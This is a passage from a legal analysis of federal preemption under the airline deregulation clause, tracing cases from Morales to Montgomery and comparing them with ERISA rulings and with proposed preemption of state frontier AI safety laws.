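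Conflict between state laws is still a weak argument against the three frontier laws. Their definitions nearly match, and a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets the other deadlines too. The audit Illinois requires costs money but doesn't conflict with the other two laws. Colorado has since replaced its law. R Street's complaint about definitions applies better to state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or health care.

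The argument about California is stronger, and the airlines offer no close parallel to it. A state's fare rules affected flights within that state, but a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state rule on how it manages the risks of training has effects everywhere. Bullock (2025) opposes broad preemption in *AI Federalism* but thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. A good state rule also protects people in the other 49 states, so the spillover is harmful only if the rule is bad. Congress can act quickly when a state's rule is bad. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, although experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk. Less than a month after the rule took effect, President Obama signed a law replacing it with a much weaker federal standard.

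Federal expertise is also a good reason for preemption, but the creation of the FAA in 1958 is a better precedent for it than the 1978 Act, which abolished an expert regulator. Military and civilian planes had been flying under separate rules, and some had collided. Congress responded by creating a single safety agency that certifies aircraft and pilots. Following this precedent for frontier AI would mean having a federal agency able to examine the models. The industry might not welcome that. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say the drug and nuclear power agencies have.

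### What Congress knew in 1978

Bullock objects to the airline comparison mainly because of timing and breadth. By 1978, states and the federal government had regulated air travel for decades, and Congress removed a category of rules that it understood. The 2025 moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI. The equivalent in 1978 would have been a ban on state laws regulating airplanes, including the pilot licensing and airport zoning laws that the 1978 Act left in place.

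Bullock is right about what Congress set out to remove, but the clause proved broader than that purpose. In *Morales*, the Court applied it to the general consumer protection laws that states had tried to use against misleading fare advertisements. Congress wrote that clause after forty years of regulating airlines, and it could easily write one as broad for AI, which it has barely begun to regulate.

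Some supporters of early preemption fear lock-in, where a bad early rule becomes hard to remove because an industry grows up around it. Bullock concedes the point, and the Board is a fair example, as it enforced rules based on the fears of 1938 until the 1970s. But a preemption clause can become just as hard to remove, and Congress has kept the airline clause since 1978. Bullock therefore prefers preemption that expires, perhaps after two years, so that Congress has to review the results. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long, because three years before the article appeared, the public had not yet seen ChatGPT.

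Fu and Phillips-Robins also found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal rule to replace it. The moratorium broke with that practice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum". The 1978 Act is not a good precedent for leaving one, because Congress had decided that nobody should regulate fares, whereas most supporters of the moratorium, as Bullock points out, promised federal AI rules later. Once state laws were preempted, Congress would have had less reason to keep that promise. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses much of this criticism by pairing preemption with federal duties on the same subject.

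Competition could replace fare control because a passenger who dislikes one airline's price can often choose another. Competition also gives airlines some reason to be safe, but Congress still kept the FAA. In Morrison and Winston's 1989 study, travelers behaved as if avoiding an airline with a recent fatal accident was worth about $78 a round trip. Competition offers much less protection against the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address. Most people killed in an AI-assisted biological attack would not be the developer's customers, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Competition may even increase the risk if a company that takes longer to test its models loses business to one that does not.

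The original reason for the airline clause would therefore justify preempting state laws that fix the price of AI services or decide which companies may offer them. The three frontier laws do neither. Uniformity and federal expertise are better reasons for displacing these laws, but both depend on a federal safety rule good enough to replace them.

In 1978 Congress could also compare regulated fares with those in California and Texas, because states had been free to regulate differently. Congress cannot yet make such a comparison for frontier AI. Only California's law is in force, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. If Congress bars states from exceeding federal requirements before then, nobody will learn what those audits would have found.

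## How courts read "related to"

Congress wrote the airline clause to keep states from regulating fares again, but the case that settled its meaning was about advertisements. By the late 1980s airlines were selling seats on the same flight at many different prices, and state attorneys general thought some advertisements for the cheapest seats misled customers. They tried to apply their states' ordinary consumer protection laws, and the airlines argued that the clause forbade it.

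The airlines won *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992) at the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has interpreted the airline clause itself in only two other cases, both about frequent-flyer programs. Each time, it started from its reading in *Morales*.

### The fare-advertising guidelines

The National Association of Attorneys General, whose members include the attorneys general of all fifty states, adopted guidelines for airlines in December 1987. The guidelines covered fare advertisements, frequent-flyer programs and compensation for passengers who give up seats on overbooked flights. The association said it was creating no new law and was only explaining how existing state laws applied to airlines.

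Under the rules on fares, a print advertisement had to list a fare's restrictions in type at least a third as large as the largest type in the advertisement, or in ten-point type if that was smaller. The advertised price had to include all taxes and surcharges. An airline could use the word "sale" only for a temporary fare well below the usual one. It also had to have enough seats at the advertised fare to meet foreseeable demand on every flight, or clearly disclose how scarce those seats were.

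The Department and the Federal Trade Commission both objected to the guidelines. In February 1988 seven attorneys general, including those of Texas and New York, nevertheless warned the major airlines that leaving surcharges out of an advertised fare broke their states' laws. In November Texas formally notified several airlines that it intended to sue.

The airlines sued first, in federal court, and won an order that stopped Texas from enforcing its law against them. The Supreme Court approved of this early suit. Texas law added penalties for each further violation, so an airline that waited would have had to obey a rule it considered invalid or risk very large penalties. An AI developer could make the same argument against New York's RAISE Act, under which the maximum penalty triples after the first violation, but only after the state threatened to enforce it. The Court narrowed the order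 to the fare-advertising rules because Texas had threatened to enforce only those.

### The 1992 test

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, started with the dictionary, where "relating to" something means having some bearing on it or connection with it. He then looked to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs the pensions, health coverage and other benefits that private employers provide. ERISA displaces state laws insofar as they "relate to any employee benefit plan". In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983), the Court had held that a state law relates to a plan if it has "a connection with or reference to" one. Scalia adopted the same test for airlines because the wording was the same. Federal law therefore preempts any state enforcement action that has a connection with, or reference to, airline rates, routes or services.

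Texas argued that Congress had meant only to stop states from setting fares and routes. Scalia replied that Congress would then have written "regulate", and pointed out that it had chosen the broader wording over a Senate bill barring state laws "determining" fares. Texas also argued that the clause covered only laws aimed at airlines, not general laws. Scalia called this "an utterly irrational loophole", since a state could then undo deregulation by applying a general law to an airline.

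Finally, Texas argued that a state law should survive if it was consistent with federal law. Its guidelines were not, since the Department opposed them and Texas's penalties were heavier than the federal ones, but the Court said consistency did not matter because nothing in the clause limits it to inconsistent state laws. A state therefore cannot enforce even an exact copy of the federal rule, so passengers lose a second enforcer as well as any stricter standards the state might have set.

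The savings clause of 1958 did not help Texas either. Scalia called it a "relic" of the period before 1978 and applied the usual rule that a specific provision overrides a general one. Otherwise, he reasoned, a state could require "reasonable rates", provide a remedy against unreasonable ones, and thereby set fares.

Under this test, the guidelines were an easy case because every fare rule referred to airfares. The Court also found a connection with fares on economic grounds. A flight costs almost the same to operate whether it is full or half empty, so airlines sell as many seats as they can at high prices, mostly to business travelers, and fill the rest at low prices. To do this, they must restrict the cheap seats and advertise them. The majority thought that long disclosures would make small advertisements impossible, and that including taxes would force airlines to run different advertisements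 in each market. It concluded that the guidelines would have a "significant impact" on fares.

This reasoning is plausible, but no court had heard evidence that fares in Texas would rise if airlines printed their restrictions in larger type. An airline can apparently establish a "significant impact" by describing how one might occur, which makes the test much easier to pass.

The Court did accept that some state laws affect fares in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" for federal law to displace them, a phrase that Scalia also took from *Shaw*. The majority gave state laws against gambling and prostitution as examples, but did not say where the line falls because this case was not close to it. Scalia added that the decision did not leave airlines free to lie to customers, since the Department could still prohibit deceptive advertisements. Passengers' protection now depended on how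 the Department used that power.

### The dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Harry Blackmun, started from the presumption against preemption and asked whether Congress had shown any intention to end state laws on deceptive advertising. Stevens argued that such laws relate to the advertising and only indirectly to the product. As a federal judge in New York had explained, state law let Pan Am charge $200 or $2,000 for a flight to London, but did not let it advertise a $200 fare if the ticket cost $2,000.

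Stevens also relied on the statute's history. State and federal bans on deceptive practices had coexisted in aviation for forty years. In 1978 Congress kept the federal ban and the savings clause, and neither the 1978 Act nor its legislative history mentioned the state bans. When the Civil Aeronautics Board proposed the words "relating to" in 1977, it told Congress that the provision just codified existing law. The committee reports said that states could not "regulate" fares, routes and services. Stevens concluded that Congress had removed the same kind of regulation from the states that it was removing at the federal level, which did not include bans on deception.

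Stevens would have ruled for Texas even under the majority's test. The airlines argued that disclosure rules would make advertisements more expensive, leading to fewer advertisements, less competition, and eventually higher fares. Almost any law that raises an airline's costs could affect fares this indirectly.

Scalia's reading fits the words of the statute better, though Stevens better explains what Congress was trying to do. The majority answered the historical argument by saying that Congress does not have to explain every consequence of a law in a committee report. Anyone drafting a preemption clause should therefore assume that judges will apply broad words as written, even if all the legislators who voted for the clause had something narrower in mind.

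### Cigarette deliveries in Maine

Congress used the same words in 1994, when it barred state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of trucking companies. In the conference report on that law, House and Senate negotiators expressly agreed with the broad interpretation in *Morales*. Trucking cases are therefore evidence of what the airline clause means.

Maine passed a law in 2003 to keep minors from buying cigarettes by mail. It required tobacco sellers to use a delivery company that would check that the recipient was the buyer and was old enough, collect a signature, and ask anyone under 27 for photo identification. Another provision treated a delivery company as knowing that a package contained tobacco if the sender was on the attorney general's list of unlicensed retailers, so the company had to check every package against the list.

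In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Ass'n* (2008), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that federal law preempted both provisions. The identification rule formally applied to tobacco sellers, but Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that its effect would be to make delivery companies offer a service that the market might not otherwise provide, and keep offering it even if they later wanted to stop. If Maine could require a special checking system, he wrote, so could every other state, creating a patchwork of rules for package delivery.

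Maine mainly defended its law by pointing to its purpose, keeping cigarettes from children, which is a widely accepted public health goal. The Court refused to create a public health exception because Congress had listed exceptions in the trucking statute, including one for vehicle safety, but none for public health. Breyer also doubted that judges could limit such an exception, since many products pose some health risk and a state could cite that risk to justify controlling routes or prices. States could still pass general laws that affect truck drivers only as members of the public, such as a ban on smoking in certain public places.

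Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result, but in a separate opinion she doubted that the drafters of a statute on trucking deregulation had expected it to make cigarettes easier for minors to get. No comprehensive federal law covered the problem, and she urged Congress to fill the gap. Congress did so two years later with the PACT Act, which requires age checks on tobacco ordered online. Until then, neither Maine nor the federal government could require a delivery company to ask for identification.

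### A towed car in New Hampshire

The U.S. Supreme Court found a limit to the trucking clause in *Dan's City Used Cars, Inc. v. Pelkey* (2013). Robert Pelkey was seriously ill in bed when a towing company took his car from an apartment parking lot after a snowstorm in 2007. He then went into the hospital to have a foot amputated and had a heart attack during the procedure. Two days before the company planned to auction the car, his lawyer told it that Pelkey wanted the car back and would pay the charges. The company held the auction anyway, received no bids, and later traded the car away without paying Pelkey anything.

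Pelkey sued for negligence and under New Hampshire's consumer protection act, the same kind of general statute that Texas had tried to use against the airlines, but this time the claims were not preempted. Congress had added words to the airline formula in the trucking statute, so the clause covers only state laws that concern a trucking company's prices, routes or services "with respect to the transportation of property". The Court held that selling a car after weeks in storage is not transportation. It also held that the claims had no connection with any service the company provided to its customers, because the tow had ended months before the conduct Pelkey complained about.

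Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, warned that the breadth of "related to" "does not mean the sky is the limit". The company had argued that Congress's list of exceptions must be complete, so that federal law displaces any state rule not on it. Ginsburg replied that the list does not mention zoning laws, yet nobody thinks a trucking company can ignore them when it chooses a site for its depot.

The Court also noted that federal law does not address the disposal of towed cars, so preemption would have left owners with no remedy. Ginsburg did not believe that a rational Congress could have intended this. But the lack of a federal replacement had not saved Maine's tobacco law five years earlier. The difference seems to be that Maine was telling delivery companies how to deliver, which is exactly what the clause covers, whereas New Hampshire was regulating something less connected to carriers'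 services. The lack of a federal rule probably helps a state only when its law's link to prices, routes or services is already weak.

Airline passengers can rely on only part of this decision. Pelkey won in large part because of the words about the transportation of property, which do not appear in the airline clause. A passenger would have to show that the dispute has nothing to do with the airline's services, which is difficult when it concerns a flight.

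### The safety exception in 2026

The newest decision concerns an exception to the main clause. Shawn Montgomery had stopped a tractor-trailer at the side of an Illinois road when another truck veered into it. Montgomery lost a leg. The broker C.H. Robinson, which matches companies that have goods to ship with trucking companies, had arranged the truck's shipment. The trucking company had only a "conditional" federal safety rating, and regulators had allegedly found problems with its drivers' qualifications, their working hours and the maintenance of its vehicles. Montgomery sued C.H. Robinson under state law for negligently hiring the trucking company.

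On 14 May 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed lower court rulings that the trucking statute preempted a claim of negligence in choosing a trucking company. The statute has an exception that preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". Both sides agreed that this authority includes common-law duties of care, so a jury's verdict in a negligence case can count as safety regulation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion gave "with respect to" its ordinary meaning, "concerning". A duty to take care when choosing a trucking company concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so the exception covered the claim. The Court did not have to decide whether the statute's main clause would otherwise have preempted it.

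C.H. Robinson objected that on this reading the exception would cancel the rule. Barrett disagreed, because many state laws on what truckers may charge or where they may drive have nothing to do with safety, and federal law still displaces those. The broker had a better argument from another part of the statute, which bars states from regulating brokers' business within a single state and has no safety exception. A state would then have more power over interstate shipments than over local ones, which is odd. Barrett conceded that the reason was not obvious but applied the text anyway, writing that it was "[b]etter to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

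The decision shows how much a written exception can help states. The Court read the safety exception as broadly as an ordinary reader would, and applied it to a company that neither owned the truck nor employed the driver. In *Rowe*, the Court had refused Maine's request to infer an exception for health from the importance of the subject.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, found the case closer than Barrett did. Kavanaugh wrote that phrases like "with respect to" and "related to" are elastic and that their breadth depends on context. The deciding context for him was that Congress had deregulated the economics of trucking but left safety regulation, including lawsuits, largely intact. Federal law also sets no real safety standards for how brokers choose trucking companies. Truck accidents killed about 5,000 people in 2022, and Kavanaugh doubted that Congress had used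 indirect language to leave brokers "in a black hole with no meaningful safety-related regulation". He also took the brokers' worries seriously, since lawsuits and insurance cost them money even when they win, and consumers will pay part of that cost.

The airline clause has no safety exception, so people injured on flights have had to rely on other arguments to keep their claims alive.

### The same words in pension law

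By 1992 the Court had read ERISA's clause broadly for nearly a decade. In *Shaw*, Delta and other employers had left pregnancy out of their disability benefits, which federal law then allowed but New York's anti-discrimination law did not. The Court held that ERISA displaced New York's law to the extent that it prohibited what federal law allowed. In 1987 it held that ERISA also displaced ordinary tort and contract suits by workers whose plans had refused to pay. Scalia's opinion in *Morales* quotes the justices' descriptions of the clause from those years, such as "expansive" and "conspicuous for its breadth".

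But benefit plans buy medical care, hire staff and invest money, so almost any state law has some connection with them. Courts had to confront this problem in a dispute over hospital bills. New York required hospitals to charge patients with commercial insurance 13% more than patients with Blue Cross, a nonprofit insurer that accepted people the commercial insurers turned away. For a time the state added a further 11%. Many employers' plans bought commercial insurance, so the surcharges raised their costs and gave them a reason to switch to Blue Cross.

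In *New York State Blue Cross Plans v. Travelers Ins* (1995), less than three years after the airline decision, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, did not preempt New York's hospital surcharges. Justice David Souter, who had not taken part in the airline case, wrote that reading "relate to" literally would leave preemption with no stopping point. He looked instead at ERISA's purpose of letting employers run their plans under one set of rules nationwide. The surcharges influenced a plan's choice of insurer but did not dictate it. Hospital prices differ among states for many reasons, including state quality standards and employment rules, so if a law were preempted just for raising prices, ERISA would have displaced most state regulation of hospitals.

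Williams (1996), in *Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers Insurance Company*, explains that the Court left open the possibility that a state law could be preempted if its indirect economic effects are so "acute" that they force a plan to adopt particular coverage or effectively restrict its choice of insurers.

Even under the narrower reading, ERISA preempted a Vermont law in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016). The law required those who paid for health care to report claims data to a database the state was building. Liberty Mutual, which paid for its own employees' health care, refused. The Court ruled 6–2 for the company because reporting and record-keeping are central to running a benefit plan and ERISA has its own rules about them. Without preemption, an employer with workers in every state might have had to file fifty different reports. The case is relevant to state frontier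 AI laws because they consist largely of reporting duties.

States did better with a law on drug prices. Pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that stand between drug plans and pharmacies, decide what a pharmacy receives for each prescription. Arkansas set a minimum for those payments and allowed pharmacies to refuse sales on which they would lose money. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the Court upheld the law 8 to 0 because it had neither a connection with nor a reference to an ERISA plan. Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* explains that the Court treated the law as a form of price regulation that did not dictate any plan's choices.

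Justice Clarence Thomas joined the *Rutledge* decision but wrote separately. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules that Arkansas Act 900* reports his view that the Court's ERISA tests have strayed from the text of the statute. Scalia had expressed a similar view in a 1997 pension case. Kavanaugh's opinion in *Montgomery* quotes his remark that applying "relate to" according to its terms was "a project doomed to failure" because everything is related to everything else. But Scalia was discussing pensions, and in 2008 he joined most of the opinion that applied the broad reading to a Maine law.

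### Why the words reach less in pension law

In both pension and airline cases, the Court still asks whether a state law has a "connection with" the federal subject. Since 1995 it has answered that question in pension cases by looking at the federal statute's purpose, and the two statutes have different purposes. Congress passed ERISA so that employers could run their benefit plans the same way everywhere, which they can still do when a state law raises the price of medicine. The 1978 Act was meant to let competition set air fares, so a state law that changes fares directly interferes with its purpose. ERISA allowed Arkansas to set a minimum price for prescriptions, but the 1978 Act would clearly preempt a minimum price for plane tickets.

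The literal reading would also have done more harm in pension law than in airline law. States have always regulated hospitals, doctors and insurers, and Congress had no federal system ready to take over. Months after passing ERISA, the same Congress enacted a law encouraging states to try regulating hospital prices, which would make little sense if ERISA had just forbidden it. The airline clause affects a single industry, and the Department of Transportation already had the power to police deception by airlines.

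The timing also helped the airlines. Congress copied the airline clause into the trucking statute in August 1994, eight months before the Court narrowed its reading of ERISA, and in *Rowe*, Justice Breyer treated the copying as approval of the broad reading. The copying is good evidence of what Congress meant about trucks in 1994, but weaker evidence of what a different Congress meant about planes in 1978.

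These reasons justify a broad reading for state laws that control prices. They are weaker for laws against misleading advertisements, which do not set an airline's prices. The Court borrowed the pension test in 1992 because the words were identical, and that reasoning should apply equally to the later, narrower version of the test. Ginsburg's opinion in *Dan's City*, a trucking case, repeats the pension cases' warning against "uncritical literalism", but the Court has not considered whether that warning would have changed the 1992 result for Texas.

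### The presumption after 2016

The presumption against preemption had helped the states in these cases. Stevens started from it in the 1992 dissent, and Souter relied on it in upholding New York's surcharges. The Supreme Court stopped applying it to express preemption clauses in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), a bankruptcy case.

Puerto Rico's three public utility companies owed more than $20 billion. In 2014 the territory passed a law allowing them to restructure their debts over the objections of some creditors, though federal bankruptcy law forbids states to pass such laws. Most of Thomas's majority opinion explains why Puerto Rico counts as a "State" under that ban. He rejected the presumption against preemption in a single sentence, citing *Gobeille*, decided a few months earlier, among other cases. But in *Gobeille* the Court had said only that no presumption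 could save a state law that intruded on a fundamental area of ERISA regulation.

The Court's decision to drop the presumption against preemption hurts the states less than it might seem to, at least where the clause says "related to". The plain wording cannot settle how far that phrase reaches, so judges still turn to context and purpose. Arkansas won unanimously four years after the Court dropped the presumption, and Montgomery's negligence claim survived ten years after.

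### A fare-advertising rule under both tests

Suppose a state requires every advertisement that mentions an airfare to give the full price, including taxes and mandatory fees, and a federal rule already requires the same.

Under the 1992 test, federal law preempts the state's rule merely because the rule refers to airfares, even though it matches a federal rule.

The legislature might then rewrite the rule to cover all sellers, so that a hotel, a gym and an airline must each advertise the full price. The text would no longer mention airfares, so the question would become whether the rule has a connection with them. The airline would argue that because taxes differ between airports, it would need a different advertisement for each market and might advertise its cheap fares less, which would weaken price competition. The Court accepted almost exactly this argument in 1992 without evidence.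 Since general laws get no exemption, the state would very probably lose again.

If courts applied the pension test, as it stands after *Rutledge*, to airlines, a law would make a "reference" to fares, routes or services only if it acted immediately and exclusively on them or could not operate without them. The rule written for airfares alone would still be preempted. The rule for all sellers would survive this test because it works the same way whether or not airlines exist.

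A state rule requiring airlines to advertise the full price would probably pass the connection test as well. Airlines could still set their own fares and routes. The rule may raise their advertising costs, but New York's surcharges also raised costs and were upheld. The airlines' best argument, drawn from *Gobeille*, would be that advertising fares nationally is central to their business and that fifty state rules would make it unmanageable. That argument would be weak against a simple duty to state the full price, particularly one that matches federal law, but stronger against the 1987 guidelines, which set type sizes and conditions for using the word "sale". If the state also required airlines to set aside enough seats to meet demand at every advertised fare, it would be deciding how they sell their seats, and its rule would fail both tests.

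The choice of test matters most for a general consumer law, which the 1992 reading overrides and the later one would probably leave in force. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Morales*, so lower courts have to follow it in airline cases. A state can enforce a full-price law against a hotel that hides a fee, but it has to leave enforcement against an airline that does the same to the Department of Transportation.

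## Which claims against airlines survived

Passengers still sue airlines under state law, and some win. The airline clause doesn't mention lawsuits over broken promises or injuries, and it doesn't define "service". Courts have spent more than forty years working out which claims it doesn't preempt, and they still disagree on some points.

### The airline's own promises

In 1988 American Airlines changed its frequent-flyer program, AAdvantage. It limited the seats members could get with their miles and added blackout dates, when they could not use miles. Members in Illinois accepted that American could do this for miles they had not yet earned, but objected to the new limits on miles they already had. They sued American for breach of contract and for violating the state's consumer fraud statute.

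The Illinois Supreme Court allowed both the fraud claim and the contract claim because it considered a frequent-flyer program peripheral to running an airline. In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, since members use miles to get free tickets and upgrades, which involve rates and services. But Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion also considered that the clause stops a state from enacting or enforcing a "law". Illinois imposed its fraud statute on airlines and could use it to police their marketing, whereas American had chosen the terms of AAdvantage itself. Ginsburg called such terms "self-imposed undertakings" and concluded that a court enforcing them is not applying the state's own policy to the airline. The members therefore lost their fraud claim and kept their contract claim, although both arose from the same facts.

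Ginsburg reasoned that Congress wanted airlines and customers to make their own bargains, and that someone had to enforce those bargains for the market to work. The Department had told the Court that it lacked the authority and the staff to settle individual contract disputes. Her reading also gave some effect to the old savings clause, which Scalia had dismissed as a relic three years earlier.

Justices Stevens and O'Connor both rejected this compromise. Stevens saw no real difference between a duty to keep promises and a duty not to lie, and would have allowed both claims. O'Connor, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the claims were alike but would have barred both. She argued that a contract binds an airline only because state law makes it binding, just as the attorneys general's advertising guidelines had force only through state fraud law. Her argument is the hardest to answer from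 the statute's text. The majority's position works better in practice, because under O'Connor's a passenger could not have sued an airline for breaking its promise.

The Court held that a judge may enforce what the parties agreed to, but may not add anything from state law or policy outside the agreement. Later cases made this condition more important.

### When the airline writes the contract

Passengers do not negotiate with airlines, so the airline usually gets the terms it wants. At oral argument in the AAdvantage case, one U.S. Supreme Court justice imagined "an oddball airline" that guaranteed a ticket holder a place on the four o'clock flight to Washington, and remarked that real airlines don't do this.

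In 2008, Northwest Airlines ended the frequent-flyer membership of S. Binyomin Ginsberg, a Minneapolis rabbi who had reached the program's highest level. The program's terms let Northwest cancel an account for abuse, including improper conduct as determined "in its sole judgment". Northwest wrote that he had contacted it 24 times since December 2007 about travel problems, including nine late bags, and that it had already given him $1,925 in vouchers, 78,500 bonus miles and $491 in cash. Ginsberg alleged that the airline had actually ended his membership to cut costs because of its merger with Delta.

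The trial judge dismissed Ginsberg's contract claim because the terms gave Northwest sole discretion. Ginsberg did not appeal that ruling and relied instead on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which in most states requires parties to a contract to treat each other fairly in carrying it out.

In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim. Justice Alito explained that the clause applies to judge-made rules as well as legislation, because what matters is a rule's effect on airlines. Minnesota does not let contracting parties opt out of the covenant, so the Court treated it as an obligation imposed by the state.

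Some states let parties opt out of the covenant, and there it can survive preemption. Northwest complained that this would leave airlines with a patchwork of rules. Alito replied that an airline could write into its terms that the covenant does not apply. A carefully drafted contract can therefore free an airline from the duty everywhere, since federal law displaces the duty in states that forbid waivers.

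Alito added that unhappy members could join a rival program or complain to the Department. He also suggested that Ginsberg might have won on his contract claim, for example by arguing that a power to punish abuse does not let an airline end a membership to save money. So a "sole judgment" clause may not protect an airline completely, but a member has to find the limit in the airline's wording. In the earlier AAdvantage case, the government had suggested that federal law might displace contract-law principles that serve a state's public policy rather than the parties' intentions. Courts use some of those principles to protect customers from unfair terms.

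Lower courts have applied the rule strictly. Ravich, in *Airline Deregulation in the Fourth Circuit*, describes a case from the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and West Virginia. Paul Weber gave up his seat on an overbooked US Airways flight for a free ticket. When he tried to use it at Thanksgiving, the airline told him it was valid only for certain seats, none of which were available. The judges dismissed his claim that US Airways had fraudulently hidden the restriction, and only his contract claim went back to state court.

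James Smith lost even his contract claim against Comair, a Delta subsidiary. Comair refused to let him board his connecting flight in Cincinnati and gave him a false reason. A supervisor later admitted that an agent in Roanoke had forgotten to ask for his photo identification. Comair defended itself by citing federal security rules and an airline's federal right to refuse passengers. The judges dismissed the claim, holding that they could not decide it without looking outside the contract. An airline can apparently defeat some contract claims through its choice of defense.

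The rule also applies to suits between businesses. Mesa Airlines, which flew regional routes under United's name, accused United of tricking it into buying planes and extending their agreement. Mesa's subsidiary WestAir accused a competitor, SkyWest, of luring United away by offering it two gates at the Los Angeles airport. In *United Airlines, Inc. v. Mesa Airlines, Inc.* (2000), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, threw out the fraud and interference claims and left the contract claims between Mesa, WestAir and United. WestAir had no contract with SkyWest to enforce. Judge Frank Easterbrook praised the result as "a system of private law" with nationally uniform federal exceptions. That is a fair description of what two airlines with lawyers can create, but it fits a passenger buying a ticket less well.

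### Injuries and the meaning of "service"

Hardly anyone has argued that the 1978 Act prevents the victims of a plane crash from suing. American Airlines' lawyer conceded in the AAdvantage case that it generally does not. Claims over accidents in the cabin were harder to decide, because those accidents often happen while the crew is serving passengers.

Frances Hodges was flying from the Caribbean to Miami when another passenger opened an overhead compartment and a case of rum fell out and cut her arm. She sued Delta for negligently letting someone stow it there. Delta argued that her claim was preempted because handling baggage is a service, although a few years earlier it had defended a very similar case without mentioning preemption.

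In *Hodges v. Delta Airlines, Inc.* (1995), the full Fifth Circuit allowed an injury suit against the airline. The court defined "services" broadly, to include ticketing, boarding, food, drink and baggage handling, but held that people could still sue over injuries caused by the operation or maintenance of an aircraft. It relied mainly on a federal law that requires airlines to carry insurance against liability for injuring people, since Congress would have had no reason to require this if nobody could sue. The court also doubted that Congress would have taken away an injured person's only remedy without saying so.

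The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, abandoned this test after about a year. One of its judges had pointed out that under it, a passenger hit by the door of a beverage cart could sue if the door swung open because a bolt was missing, but not if a flight attendant had forgotten to latch it. In *Charas v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1998), the court considered five suits together, including one from a passenger whose shoulder was dislocated by a service cart and one from a passenger who tripped over a bag that a flight attendant had allegedly left in the aisle. The judges held that "service" means where, when and how often an airline flies. It doesn't include drinks, luggage or help for passengers, so ordinary injury claims can go ahead.

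The Ninth Circuit's definition is easier to apply and suits a word that appears beside "rates" and "routes". But the Supreme Court had already treated upgrades as services in the AAdvantage case, and upgrades have nothing to do with schedules. The Ninth Circuit also relied on the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court has since stopped applying to express preemption clauses. In a later suit over in-flight deals, a court refused to follow the Ninth Circuit's definition, which it considered a minority view, according to a summary by the law firm Severson.

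The two definitions usually lead to the same result for physical injuries, but they differ more on mistreatment that leaves no injury. The Fifth Circuit still regarded boarding as a service, and it approved of an earlier decision that had overturned a large jury award to a man American Airlines had removed from a flight for being drunk and loud.

### Passengers held on planes

On 2 January 1999 a snowstorm stranded Northwest planes on the taxiways in Detroit, some for as long as eleven hours. *Legal Turbulence* (Rosenthal 2002) reports that few had enough food and that many had overflowing toilets. Northwest kept its planes out after every other airline had shut down, against the advice of its own airport managers. When passengers sued, it argued that federal law preempted their claims because they concerned its service. Two years later it settled for $7.1 million. Northwest evidently saw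 some risk of losing, but the settlement set no precedent for later passengers.

Passengers in New York did worse. Katharine Biscone spent eleven hours on a JetBlue plane at Kennedy airport in February 2007 and brought a class action for $4.8 million, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Courthouse News reports that the trial judge let only her claims for negligence and breach of contract proceed. In December 2012 an appeals court agreed that the 1978 Act barred the others, which included fraud and false imprisonment. JetBlue also raised preemption in *Joseph et al v. JetBlue Airways Corporation*, a suit by passengers kept on the ground for more than seven hours in October 2011. The Northern District of New York, a federal trial court, dismissed all of their claims. The state legislature had passed a passenger rights law, but a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2008 (Raffaele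 2008, *Second Circuit Declares New York’s Passenger Bill of Rights Unconstitutional*).

A passenger hit by a falling suitcase has a stronger claim under state law than one kept for eleven hours on a plane without a working toilet. Courts connect the physical injury from the suitcase with flying the plane safely. Courts that define "service" broadly treat the wait as part of the service, so the delayed passenger has to show that the airline broke a promise in its contract.

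### Work breaks and carbon claims

Many state laws raise an airline's costs without mentioning passengers. California requires employers to give workers off-duty meal and rest breaks, and flight attendants based there sued Virgin America for not providing them. The Ninth Circuit held in *Virgin America v. Bernstein* that the 1978 Act preempts such a general law only if it binds an airline to a particular price, route or service.

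Virgin asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and nineteen states supported the airline. *Brief of Georgia et al. as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners* argues that flight attendants have safety duties while the plane is in the air and so cannot go off duty. It says that complying with California's rules would force airlines to carry extra crew in seats they could have sold or to schedule fewer flights, and that regional airlines would stop flying to some small airports. It also says that four other federal appeals courts ask whether a law has a "significant impact" on prices, routes or services, a test that is easier for airlines to meet. Texas signed the brief, though it had argued for a narrow reading of the clause in the fare-advertising case. The states wanted federal law to protect their residents' flights from California's rules, even if that meant giving up some of their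 own power over airlines.

On 30 June 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported Virgin. The decision stayed in force in the western states, but the Court did not endorse it for the rest of the country, so the same labor law could be valid against an airline in one region and preempted in another.

The Federalist Society's *California Labor Laws, Interstate Carriers, and Federal Preemption*, a commentary on this and two related cases, proposes asking whether a law affects an airline's dealings with its customers or is several steps removed from them. Under this test, California could regulate airline pay stubs, but its break requirements would probably be preempted because they affect seats and takeoffs. The test sounds sensible, though judges could easily disagree about how many steps are enough to avoid preemption.

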